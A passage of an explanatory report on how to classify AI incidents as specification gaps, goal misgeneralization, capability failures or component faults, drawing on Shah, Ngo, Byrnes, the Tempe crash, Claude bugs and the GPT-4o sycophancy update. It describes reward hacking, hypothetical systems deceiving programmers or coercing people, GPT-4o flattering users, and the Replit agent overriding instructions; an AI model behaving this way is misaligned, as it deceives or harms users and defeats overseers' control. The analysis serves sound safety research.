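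Shah guessed that people respond to how someone describes a failure, so a description of the training process suggests outer misalignment and a description of the system's reasoning suggests inner misalignment. Most failures of this kind involve both training and some reasoning by the trained system. If he is right, two accurate reports of one incident could lead to different labels because one reporter interviewed the training team and the other read the model's reasoning logs.

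The quiz is weak evidence about how often this happens, because the group was small, the scenarios were far from ordinary incidents, and Shah gave no exact counts. He also noted that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the scenarios, and that he was much less sure researchers would be confused if they had time to think. The logical point does not depend on how many people got it wrong.

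### Sorting by objective

Shah then examined three ways to make the categories precise. The first defines outer misalignment as a difference between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment as a difference between the design and revealed objectives.

The design objective for the pull requests could be either how useful a programmer judges the code to be or how likely a programmer is to merge it. The two gave identical rewards throughout training. They differ on the farm, where the captives merge useless print statements. The failure is inner misalignment if the objective was usefulness, and outer misalignment if it was the probability of a merge.

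Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be reward functions with *r*₁(*s*) = *r*₂(*s*) for every situation *s* in the training set *T*. For a farm *f* outside *T*, *r*₁(*f*) is low and *r*₂(*f*) is high. Training uses only the situations in *T*, so it produces the same system with either function. The developers never gave a reward for *f*, but the label depends on the one they would have given.

A reader of Shah's argument replied that developers often can find out what reward the system would have received in the new situation, by running the reward function on it or asking the human raters. The reader objected instead that a reward the system never received had no influence on what it learned, so it is a strange way to explain what the system did. Shah accepted this as another good reason for doubt.

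Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts from a similar test. If a system behaves incompetently in a new environment, that is a capability failure. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the person classifying the incident scores the behaviour with the original reward function. A high score indicates a misspecified reward, and a low score indicates goal misgeneralization. Ngo thinks this works when the new environment resembles the old one or the reward is fairly general. After a large change, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, which makes the two labels harder to tell apart.

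### Sorting by generalization

The second method uses only the feedback the system actually received. If some of that feedback was bad, the failure is outer misalignment. If all of it was good and the system still behaved badly later, the failure is inner misalignment. The person classifying the incident no longer has to imagine rewards for situations outside training, but may still have to ask what reward a different action would have earned to judge whether the feedback was good.

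The two methods can disagree about an accident. Suppose the delivery robot cuts off a cyclist. Its reward ignores cyclists, and the company trained it in a town with no bicycles. The accident is a specification gap if we sort by objective, because the reward function would give a good score for cutting off a cyclist. If we sort by generalization, it is goal misgeneralization, because every reward the robot received in training was correct.

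Shah liked none of the three methods overall, but he thought one benefit of the second was that it matches the available remedies more closely. If the reward is wrong only in situations that training never reached, correcting it does not change the system. The company could add a penalty for making cyclists swerve, retrain in the same town and get the same robot. This argument has a limit, because changing only the town would also fail. A robot trained with the old reward in a city full of bicycles would learn to cut in. The company has to change both the reward and the town, and neither label alone would lead it to do so.

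The method also needs a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, both pull-request scenarios are inner misalignment, because the programmers approved only useful code. But the definition could also require that the system produced the rewarded outputs for the right reasons. The second scenario is then outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to deceive them, and the first is ambiguous. Even with a fixed definition, someone has to decide how many instances of bad feedback make a failure outer misalignment.

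Systems that keep learning after release have no clear end of training. Shah proposes choosing a point in time and treating everything the system learned from before then as training data and what follows as the test. For a harmful plan, he would choose the moment the system begins to carry it out. A robot that updates itself every night could therefore have a different training set on the day of each accident.

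### Sorting by root cause

In the third method, Ngo asks whether incorrect training rewards or the system's inductive biases mainly caused the misbehaviour. Inductive biases are the tendencies that determine which of several possible lessons a model learns from the same data. This method avoids using the old reward to score new situations, and it can at least address cases where the reward was slightly wrong and the model also generalised badly.

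Shah considered classifying failures as outer or inner by root cause an improvement, but hard to make precise because a failure often has no single root cause. Ngo had already called the classification rough, since rewards and biases both contribute to everything a trained system does. He suggested measuring how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. A failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected training examples had a large effect, and clearly inner if strong biases would have caused it despite almost any change to the rewards.

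The robot that cuts in front of bicycles fits the first description if it met some cyclists in training, because correcting the rewards for those encounters would probably have prevented the accident. The robot that follows pedestrians is closer to the second, because a larger penalty would have made almost no difference in a town where people hardly ever had to brake. But its problem comes as much from the choice of town as from any bias of the model, and neither of Ngo's two causes clearly covers that choice.

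Ngo's measure also depends on the available technology. Developers currently reward behaviour, but some researchers have proposed also rewarding or penalising a network's internal activity. If that works, developers could correct more failures by changing the reward, and those failures would be reclassified from inner to outer. Ngo sees this as an advantage because it turns obscure problems into ones that people know how to fix. In an incident database, however, someone in 2030 might relabel a case from 2022 without any new information about it.

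### Where the distinction holds

Shah concluded that people should not try to place arbitrary failures on the outer–inner axis, and should instead talk about things like feedback quality and the distribution of training data. But he accepted that some cases are clear. He counted CoastRunners, in which a boat in a racing game collected points by circling instead of finishing the race, as specification gaming, and CoinRun, the coin-collecting game described earlier, as goal misgeneralization. A program computed the reward in both games, so people can readily agree on what the reward would be in a situation that training never included.

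Byrnes defended the distinction more broadly. In a reply to Shah, he classified both pull-request scenarios as inner misalignment because nobody can identify a moment in training when the system received a reward for doing something its programmers did not want. His test requires only a record of the system's behavior and rewards in training.

The test assumes what Byrnes calls "behaviorist rewards", which depend only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world, as almost all rewards in reinforcement learning do. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), he writes that the two categories sometimes break down when the reward also depends on what the system is thinking, for example when a tool that reads the model's internal activity influences the reward. He defends the distinction but expects it to become less useful, because he thinks advanced AI will need rewards that depend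 on the system's thoughts.

Shah replied that Byrnes was sorting by generalization and had chosen the first definition of good feedback. With that definition, they give the same answer for both scenarios. They disagree about whether the labels are useful, since Shah expects most real failures to be a complicated mix. Their exchange is fairly encouraging for classifying incidents, because a shared definition removes one source of disagreement and people can apply it without first settling what misalignment is.

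### Incorrect and underspecified goals

In a more recent paper (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw the line differently, attributing misalignment to a specification that is either incorrect or underspecified. An incorrect specification leads to specification gaming, while an underspecified one can lead to goal misgeneralization, because several goals fit it equally well on the training data but differ on new data.

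This seems to contradict the 2022 paper, in which Shah and colleagues wrote that a system may pursue an undesired goal "even when the specification is correct". When DeepMind (2022) announced that paper, it presented this as the crucial contrast with specification gaming. The two accounts are compatible if they use "specification" to mean different things. In CoinRun, the rule for giving reward is correct in every possible level. But the agent trains only on levels where going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward, so it gets incomplete evidence about the rule.

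If an underspecified goal is an inadequate specification, goal misgeneralization looks like a kind of specification gap. Some researchers do treat underspecification as a specification problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes goal misspecification as "often due to under-specification". One person replying to Shah's quiz went further and called reinforcement learning itself a failure of outer alignment, because rewards never provide enough information to specify a goal fully. Byrnes, by contrast, puts ambiguous rewards under inner alignment. His example is a penalty for lying that the system could equally well learn as a penalty for getting caught.

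The label "specification gap" would be nearly useless if it also covered goals left underspecified by the training data. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with more than one goal, so every trained system is underspecified in this sense, including those that work well. Someone classifying an incident could then call any wrongly learned goal a specification gap without examining the reward.

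One workable way to distinguish a specification gap from goal misgeneralization is to check whether the omission is in the reward function or the training examples. A reward function that omits cyclists still scores a situation in which one swerves, but the score includes no penalty. The omission makes the reward incorrect, so it is a specification gap. If the training set omits darting pedestrians, the reward function never scores that situation because it doesn't arise in training. If the reward is correct and only the examples are missing, the resulting error is goal misgeneralization. An omission from a hand-written rulebook is also a specification gap, since a system that follows rules has not learned a goal from examples.

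The 2025 paper warns that bad training inputs and flawed reasoning in the model "may not be clearly separable", and gives a new version of the pull-request case. This time the reviewers make mistakes, and the system is rewarded according to how many of its pull requests they deploy. It learns to get pull requests deployed, taking shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The paper says this could be because the system was rewarded for code with subtle flaws, or because it has a long-term goal of getting code deployed. It also notes that writing good code and getting code deployed were both consistent with the training information. Shah's quiz avoided this complication by assuming, unrealistically, that the reviewers were perfect.

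### Naming the reference specification

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes much of the trouble to an unstated division of responsibilities between the reward function and the training process. Its example is a narrow question-answering system that kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions so that it can score higher. Rewarding correct answers seems right for that task, but it is unclear whether the reward should have included a ban on kidnapping or the system should have picked one up in training. The paper proposes deciding on the division of responsibilities in advance.

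The person classifying an incident usually starts after the accident, when it is too late to assign responsibilities. They can still name the specification they are judging the system against, and should do so, with its date and owner, before choosing a label. This specification might be a camera's design document, a reward function, a system's written requirements or a user's prompt. The reference to it should be specific enough for a second person to find the same one.

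The date of a specification matters because companies revise their specifications, often because of the accident being classified. If a delivery company first requires its robots to avoid cyclists in June, a robot that hit one in May did not violate that requirement. For a trained system, the relevant reward is the one used in training, which may differ from the one on file when the accident happened. It also matters whose specification it is, because developers, deployers and users all write them, and a gap in one may not be a gap in the others.

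For the robot whose reward ignored cyclists, the record might read: "Reward function, version 3, used in training in March, owned by the training team. Specification gap." A colleague who thinks the March requirements are the better reference can add a second entry with its own label. The two labels may differ without either classifier being wrong, so anyone measuring agreement can compare labels that use the same reference.

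Public reports rarely include a reward function, so the reference will often be a prompt or the company's published documentation. Either can still help narrow down the cause. In the Replit incident, the reference could be the user's reported instructions not to make changes. The agent's harmful changes violated those instructions, so the cause was not a gap in what the user asked for. A flaw in the training reward or the software remains possible.

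## Testing for a component fault

Once an investigator has named the specification to judge a system against, a component fault should be the easiest of the three causes to confirm, because many parts can be compared with a written design. Safety engineers have long had to tell broken parts from inadequate designs, and their methods work fairly well for AI incidents unless the suspect part is a trained model.

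### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that form a causal chain. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

In the case of the delivery robot with late images, the fault is the bug in the software update. It stays dormant until images start to queue. It then gives the planning software a two-second-old picture of the cycle lane, which is the error. The failure occurs when the robot rolls off the kerb. If the robot had been standing still, the same error would not have caused a failure.

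The chain also repeats between parts of the system. When the camera software fails to deliver a fresh image, the planning software receives bad input, so the failure of one part acts as a fault for the next. An investigator can work backwards from the incident at the kerb, part by part, to find one that received good input but produced bad output.

Finding a fault in this sense does not establish a malfunction. Avižienis and colleagues also count mistakes and omissions in the specification as faults, so the reward that ignores cyclists contains a fault even though the robot does exactly what it rewards. They also include deliberate compromises, which people often recognise as faults only after something goes wrong. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so someone has to decide where the chain of causes starts. A reader who finds the word "fault" in a post-mortem,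 the written investigation of an incident, still has to check whether a part departed from its design or the design was wrong.

### Two standards for road vehicles

The car industry handles these two problems under separate standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction may be a chip that fails at random or a programming mistake in every copy of the software. The standard assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended.

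ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) drops that assumption and covers functions that work as intended but are not good enough. An "insufficiency of specification" is a specification that leads to hazardous behaviour, often because it is incomplete. For example, a cruise control may follow the car in front too closely because nobody fully specified the distance. A "performance insufficiency" is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's short range. Either can go unnoticed until a particular traffic situation, called the "triggering condition", activates it.

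The late images would fall under ISO 26262, and the reward that ignores cyclists would be an insufficiency of specification. The robot that cannot make out a cyclist in snow has a performance insufficiency, which is close to what this report calls a capability failure. The robot that follows pedestrians is harder to classify because ISO 21448 mentions unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms but does not define a term for a wrongly learned goal.

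ISO concedes that one could interpret all these insufficiencies as systematic faults. It separates them because engineers need different measures against them.

### Three tests

In the **departure test**, the investigator checks whether a part departed from its own specification. For the late images, this means comparing the age of each image in the log with the age the design allows. If an image is too old, there is a fault, but that fault may not have caused the harm. A large system can contain many dormant faults, and a determined investigator will probably find one. A log with no reported problems doesn't rule out a fault, because the system reports only the problems it was built to detect. For example, a camera that delivers old images on schedule may report no problem.

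In the **restoration test**, the investigator returns the suspect part to its specified state, changes nothing else, and checks whether the harm recurs. If the robot now waits for the cyclist, the harm depended on the late images. If it still rolls out, the late images were either irrelevant or not the only cause.

A common mistake in this test is to install a better part instead of restoring the old one. A sharper camera might help the robot in snow, but that would not mean the original camera was broken. Intermittent faults also make the test difficult. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that remain in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, so engineers struggle to reproduce them. If a fault causes the harm in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs with the fault still present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p*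 is 2%, there is about a 36% chance of 50 clean runs even if the repair did nothing. It takes about 150 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The investigator should therefore reproduce the harm with the suspect part in place before treating its absence after the repair as evidence of a component fault.

The **healthy-copy test** is whether the harm recurs in an identical system with no known faults, under the same conditions. If it does, no broken part is needed to explain the harm, and investigators turn to the specification, the training or the limits of the technology. If it doesn't, something was probably wrong with the original unit.

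Deciding what counts as a healthy copy is difficult. Every robot that received the same update has the same bug, so a second robot from the same production line would also roll into the cycle lane, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that nothing was broken. Avižienis and colleagues similarly note that two identical channels in a backup system can protect against hardware wear, because each wears out separately, but not against a consistent design fault, which affects both. A healthy copy has to be one that somebody has checked against the design. For software, that is often an earlier version or an independent implementation.

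### Claude's degraded answers

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began reporting worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem first looked like normal variation. From the outside, it could equally have been a badly retrained model or a deliberate cut in quality to save money. Few cases have such a detailed public explanation, though some definitions of an AI incident would exclude worse answers that hurt nobody.

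Anthropic traced the reports to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. One, introduced on 5 August, misrouted requests, and another corrupted the model's output. At the worst point, 16% of requests to one model were affected, according to InfoQ. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made them harder to recognise as faults.

The departure test works well here, even though nobody can write down in advance what Claude should answer to every question. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) says the company holds them to "strict equivalence standards", so the choice of chip should not affect the quality of the answers. This requirement is a specification for the infrastructure, and it applies whatever the model has learned. If one platform corrupts the output and another does not, the infrastructure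 has departed from its specification.

Other companies' cloud platforms also serve Claude, and they provided something close to a healthy copy for comparison. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* reports that the output-corruption bug did not affect them, whereas a badly trained model would have given bad answers everywhere. The evidence from restoration is less direct. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, engineers reported on 12 September that they had deployed mitigations and saw no ongoing issues. A few days without problems would not prove much about intermittent bugs, but together with the other two tests, this evidence makes a strong case for a malfunction. The main reservation is that nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to prefer a bug as the explanation over a deliberate reduction in quality.

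A similar episode in 2026 had a more complicated explanation. Users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, to reduce long waits.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude appeared forgetful and repetitive.
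- On 16 April, it added an instruction telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Together with other changes to the instructions, this hurt the quality of its code.

Only the March 26 change was a malfunction. The design was to clear the reasoning once, but the code cleared it repeatedly. The other two changes were specification gaps, because they did what Anthropic's engineers had specified and the engineers later decided they had specified the wrong thing.

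Anthropic reversed the two design choices and fixed the bug, and each correction removed its part of the problem, so restoration could not have distinguished the bug from the design choices. When engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time, they found that the length limits accounted for a 3% drop on one evaluation. This was a properly conducted restoration test, but it showed only which change mattered. Determining whether that change was a fault requires comparing it with the design.

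The caching bug also shows that failing to reproduce a problem can mislead investigators. Anthropic was running an unrelated internal experiment on message queues, and a separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. So engineers who tested the tool often saw it work normally, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

### The Tempe crash

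On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. From this summary alone, the crash looks like a sensor or software failure.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the software's view of her second by second:

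| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
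| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a new object after each change, so it did not detect that she was crossing. The design also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The human operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but she had been looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not brake hard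 to soften the impact.

The departure test shows no broken part. The system reported no sensor or system failures, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. The lack of reported failures would not be enough to rule out a fault, but investigators also examined a playback of the sensor data, which showed that the sensors had detected the pedestrian in time. The system discarded her tracked path and held back the brakes, as it was designed to do.

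The rest of Uber's Volvo fleet ran the same software, so another car that received the same sequence of labels should have behaved the same way. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, but that is weak evidence of a fault in this particular car, because a trip tests the rules that failed here only if someone pushes a bicycle across the road at night.

Two simulations resemble restoration tests. Volvo modelled its own emergency braking system, which Uber's setup switched off during automated driving. The simulated system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system may have avoided fewer collisions. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact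 and braked in time.

Both simulations used a different design instead of restoring a part to its specified state, so they are evidence that the original design was inadequate, not that a part was broken. Uber's new software also changed several things at once. It kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, allowed for people crossing mid-block, and no longer paused before braking. A run that changed only the tracking rule would have given better evidence of which changes mattered.

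The rules for tracking and braking are therefore specification gaps, because the software followed them and they did not capture what anyone wanted the car to do when a person walked into its path. Uber could have foreseen part of this, since its operators occasionally met people crossing mid-block and their training covered such situations. In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the braking pause would still be a deliberate fault resulting from a trade-off.

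These labels describe only the software's part in the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### Can a trained model be a faulty part?

Automated driving systems use neural networks to tell a pedestrian from a bicycle. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's numerical weights, and no document states what each weight should be. When a network mislabels someone, an investigator therefore cannot point to a line of code that departs from the design.

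Engineers can judge the network as a single part without examining its weights. Avižienis and colleagues allow engineers to treat a component as indivisible when they cannot discern its internal structure or have no interest in it. For example, engineers can tell that a thermometer is faulty if it reads ten degrees too low, even if they do not know how it works. On this reading, a network that is supposed to recognise pedestrians but labels one as a bicycle is a faulty component, and its incorrect label is the fault that reaches the planning software.

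The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody expects a network to be right every time. If the requirement is to recognise 99% of pedestrians, a network that just meets it will miss about 10 in every 1,000, so a single miss does not show that the network fails the requirement. Thirty misses in a new sample of 1,000 would be good evidence that it does, provided the sample came from the conditions the requirement covers.

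ISO treats misclassification as a performance insufficiency, meaning a lack of ability, and it assigns the shortcomings of AI algorithms in general to ISO 21448. In one of its examples, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. In this report's terms, that misclassification would be a capability failure. The remedy supports this reading, because a programmer fixes a bug by making the code match an existing design, but engineers can't work out from a 99% accuracy target which weights to change. They have to collect more data, retrain the network or add a better sensor.

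One could also blame the requirements. ISO gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification leaves it out. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and unknown objects, and a woman walking beside a bicycle arguably fits two of them. Unless Uber had decided which one should apply, "bicycle" was not clearly wrong. The requirements for the rest of the system matter too, since labels will sometimes change from moment to moment. The software could have kept track of her movement anyway, as Uber's later version did. The NTSB similarly concluded that Uber should have anticipated such limitations and added layers of protection against them.

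The NTSB's account of the wrong labels is not entirely consistent. In one passage, it attributes them to a design that did not account for people crossing mid-block. Later, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross there, and that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The later explanation is more plausible. An assumption about where people cross would directly affect the predicted path, but it is less obvious why that assumption would make the software label a person as a vehicle.

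It seems best to reserve "malfunction" for cases where there is something definite to restore. A trained network can qualify if the company deployed a corrupted file or the wrong version, or if a bug in the training code attached the wrong labels to the examples. An investigator can compare the deployed file with the one the company approved, and run the recorded sensor data through a clean copy. If the clean copy makes the same mistake, file corruption is not needed to explain it. The training code needs a separate check, because any bug there would also affect the clean copy.

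If these checks find nothing, the mistake is a capability failure when the requirements covered the situation but the network could not handle it, and a specification gap when the requirements omitted it. Under this rule, a network that never reached its written target of 99% would count as a capability failure, which is awkward because most engineers would call a radar defective if it never reached its specified range. But treating the missed target as a component fault would be worse, because two companies could deploy the same network, see it make the same mistake, and get different labels only because one had written down a target. The incident record should still include the missed target.

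Under this rule, the wrong labels in Tempe were probably a capability failure, and the software's rule of discarding the woman's path each time the label changed was a specification gap. If Uber had never decided how its software should label a person pushing a bicycle, that was also a specification gap.

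## Telling a specification gap from a wrongly learned goal

In Tempe, investigators could read the rule that discarded the pedestrian's path, because a programmer had written it, but nobody writes down the goal a system learns in training. If a trained system causes harm even though every part matches its design, investigators have to work out from its behaviour and training records whether the reward was wrong, the system learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, or it could not do the task at all.

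### Three questions, in order

Shah and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization by three conditions that must hold in the new setting where things go wrong: the system can achieve the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The paper provisionally defines a system as "capable" of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well in a short time compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training. The system's behaviour fits a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning.

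An earlier definition, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, required only that the system act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues added the capability condition to exclude systems that could not have pursued the intended goal.

Their definition takes the intended goal from the scoring function used in training, so it presupposes that this function is right. An investigator can't presuppose that, and has to check it first:

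1. Was the training feedback correct? Search the training records for similar behaviour that earned a reward, then run the reward function on the incident itself. If the bad behaviour scores well, the cause is a specification gap.
2. Could the system have done the right thing in the conditions it met? If not, the cause is a capability failure.
3. Does the behaviour fit some other specific goal? If not, the system generalised badly, but there are no grounds for saying that it pursued a wrong goal, and the cause stays open.

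If the answer to all three questions is yes, the incident is goal misgeneralization. The order of the questions matters because a system with a flawed reward can also be capable of the right behavior and skilfully pursue something else. An investigator who started with the second question would mistake many specification gaps for wrongly learned goals.

For the delivery robot that follows pedestrians, the company would run its reward function on the accident and find that it penalises making the cyclist swerve. It would then replay the scene without pedestrians, and the robot would wait. The third question needs more care, because almost any behaviour fits some goal in hindsight. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the maximum. As a further safeguard, the company could use the proposed goal to predict new behaviour. If the robot's goal is to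 follow people, it should also stand still beside pedestrians who are chatting next to an empty lane.

The second question has a weakness too. A few hundred pictures of snowy streets might be enough to teach the robot's vision model to recognise cyclists in snow. That would be quick compared with training from scratch, so under the definition the robot would count as capable even before the extra training. Shah and colleagues applied a stricter test when choosing their examples: the system must visibly keep its abilities in the new setting. The stricter test is better for incidents because it depends on what the deployed system could do at the time of the incident.

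### Laboratory cases

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats, which earned a higher score than it could have got by finishing the race. OpenAI had used the game's score as the reward. Because that reward favoured circling, this is a specification gap, even though the agent steered skilfully.

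For CoinRun, the coin-collecting game described earlier, the answer to all three questions is yes. The reward was correct, and when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end. It could reach a coin, since it had done so throughout training, and "get to the end" describes its behaviour well. Shah and colleagues later trained an agent on more varied levels, which prevented the problem. The reward rule had not changed, so this result supports a diagnosis of goal misgeneralization.

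The sphere-visiting agent described earlier is a subtler case. In training, the expert sometimes dropped out partway, so the agent also learned to remember the order. Shah and colleagues call the bot that replaced the expert an "anti-expert". It visited the spheres in the worst possible order and never dropped out. By following it, the agent scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

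A score below random is useful evidence of skill. An agent that moves at random, or not at all, usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1 because it rarely reaches any sphere, whereas a large negative score requires finding one wrong sphere after another. When the same agent got stuck with its view flipped upside down, Shah and colleagues classed that as a failure of capability. The quick-tuning test might point to a different classification, because an agent that already knows how to navigate might adapt to a flipped view fairly fast. The behavior still clearly doesn't show a wrong goal, because "stay near the top of the map" is too trivial to count as one.

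The first question is slightly harder to answer here than in CoinRun. The agent earned nothing for following its partner, but a second training signal scored how well it predicted the partner's position. Shah and colleagues reasonably treat the feedback as correct, since predicting where somebody is differs from following them. The second signal may still have made following easier to learn. Commercial models train on many more than two signals, so this complication is probably common.

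#### Monster Gridworld

As described earlier, agents in Monster Gridworld kept a preference for shields after training on 25-step episodes, but not after training on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. This is because two goals compete, one to prefer shields while monsters are around and the other to prefer them always. Let *p* be the share of training time without monsters, and *d* the average reward per step that an agent with the second goal loses in that time by picking up useless shields and missing apples. Training then penalises the second goal by about *pd* per step. This penalty is negligible in 25-step episodes, because *p* is close to zero, but *p* is large enough to matter in the longer episodes.

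More reward for apples would raise *d*, but because *p* is near zero, it would have as little effect as a larger penalty has on the robot that follows pedestrians. The agents trained on 25 steps also had the relevant information, since they ate some apples and earned points for them. Training left the wrong goal in place because that goal hardly reduced their reward.

Over 100 test episodes, the agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than the others, but they did not ignore apples, so their behaviour fell between the two goals. A real system may well do the same, and an investigator who looks for a single goal pursued without exception could miss it.

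#### Trees and sums

In another grid world, an agent received reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The best policy was to chop slowly when trees were scarce. The agent learned continuously, and at first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. It became good enough to clear almost the whole forest, received almost no reward for a long period, and only then learned to chop sustainably.

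The investigator has to score the whole course of behaviour over the period that the designers cared about. Felling the last tree earned a reward at that moment, but restraint would have earned more over the long run, because a standing forest yields more wood. An investigator who scored only the felling would answer the first question "no" and wrongly blame the reward. The reward would have been at fault if the designers had set up training to value only the next few steps.

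Wrong goals can arise without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request from the user. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could do the sum, and the prompt included an instruction to answer once every value was known. The behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question first. This laboratory case is the closest to everyday use because customers also put examples into prompts. A customer who found the fault could test the explanation in minutes by adding an example with no unknowns.

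In all these cases the researchers controlled the training and could rerun it. Many of the examples were designed to produce a wrong goal, so they are poor evidence of how often systems learn one in practice, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Predicting which goal a system will learn is an open problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) approaches it by comparing more than 100 training sequences across over 250 unfamiliar environments.

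### Deployed models

Shah and colleagues discuss one commercial system, InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. This may have been goal misgeneralization. If most of the training questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" would have fitted them as well as the intended goal did. But it may instead have been a specification gap, because OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness above the other two aims, so they may have preferred harmful answers to unhelpful ones.

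One of InstructGPT's developers did not know what the ratings for such questions were, but guessed that they were inconsistent, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others rejecting it. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. The ratings themselves would help to settle it.

#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health.

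The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A simplified formula shows how a sensible signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer beats an agreeable one by *a* points on the main reward, and the agreeable answer wins by *b* points on user ratings. If the ratings have weight *w*, training favours the agreeable answer whenever *wb* > *a*. The fault can lie entirely in *w*, even if both signals are informative. OpenAI has not published its formula, but its explanation has this form.

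A capability failure is unlikely. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release, and says this mitigated much of the harm. Changing the prompt is the quickest way to tune a model, so the model had not lost the ability to answer less flatteringly.

A specification gap is the best available label. OpenAI's written standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company says its reward probably encouraged it. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because the update also included changes to memory and data freshness, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed. Going back to the old model undid all the changes at once, so the recovery doesn't show which of them caused the sycophancy. Better evidence would come from retraining without the ratings signal, or from using the April reward to score pairs of candid and flattering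 answers.

Generalization may also have played a part. Users might have rewarded mild flattery, and the model might have generalized from that to endorsing a user's rage. To find out, somebody would have to check whether the worst answers earned high rewards in training or first appeared after release. OpenAI's tests before release could not have settled this, because none tracked sycophancy. The standard tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

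No one appears to have publicly shown that an incident in a deployed system was pure goal misgeneralization, though such incidents may still be happening. To show it, a company would have to establish that nothing in its training feedback favoured the behaviour, which is very hard when the feedback includes large numbers of ratings from many people. A specification gap is much easier to confirm because one kind of bad reward is enough evidence.

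### Changing what a model believes about its grader

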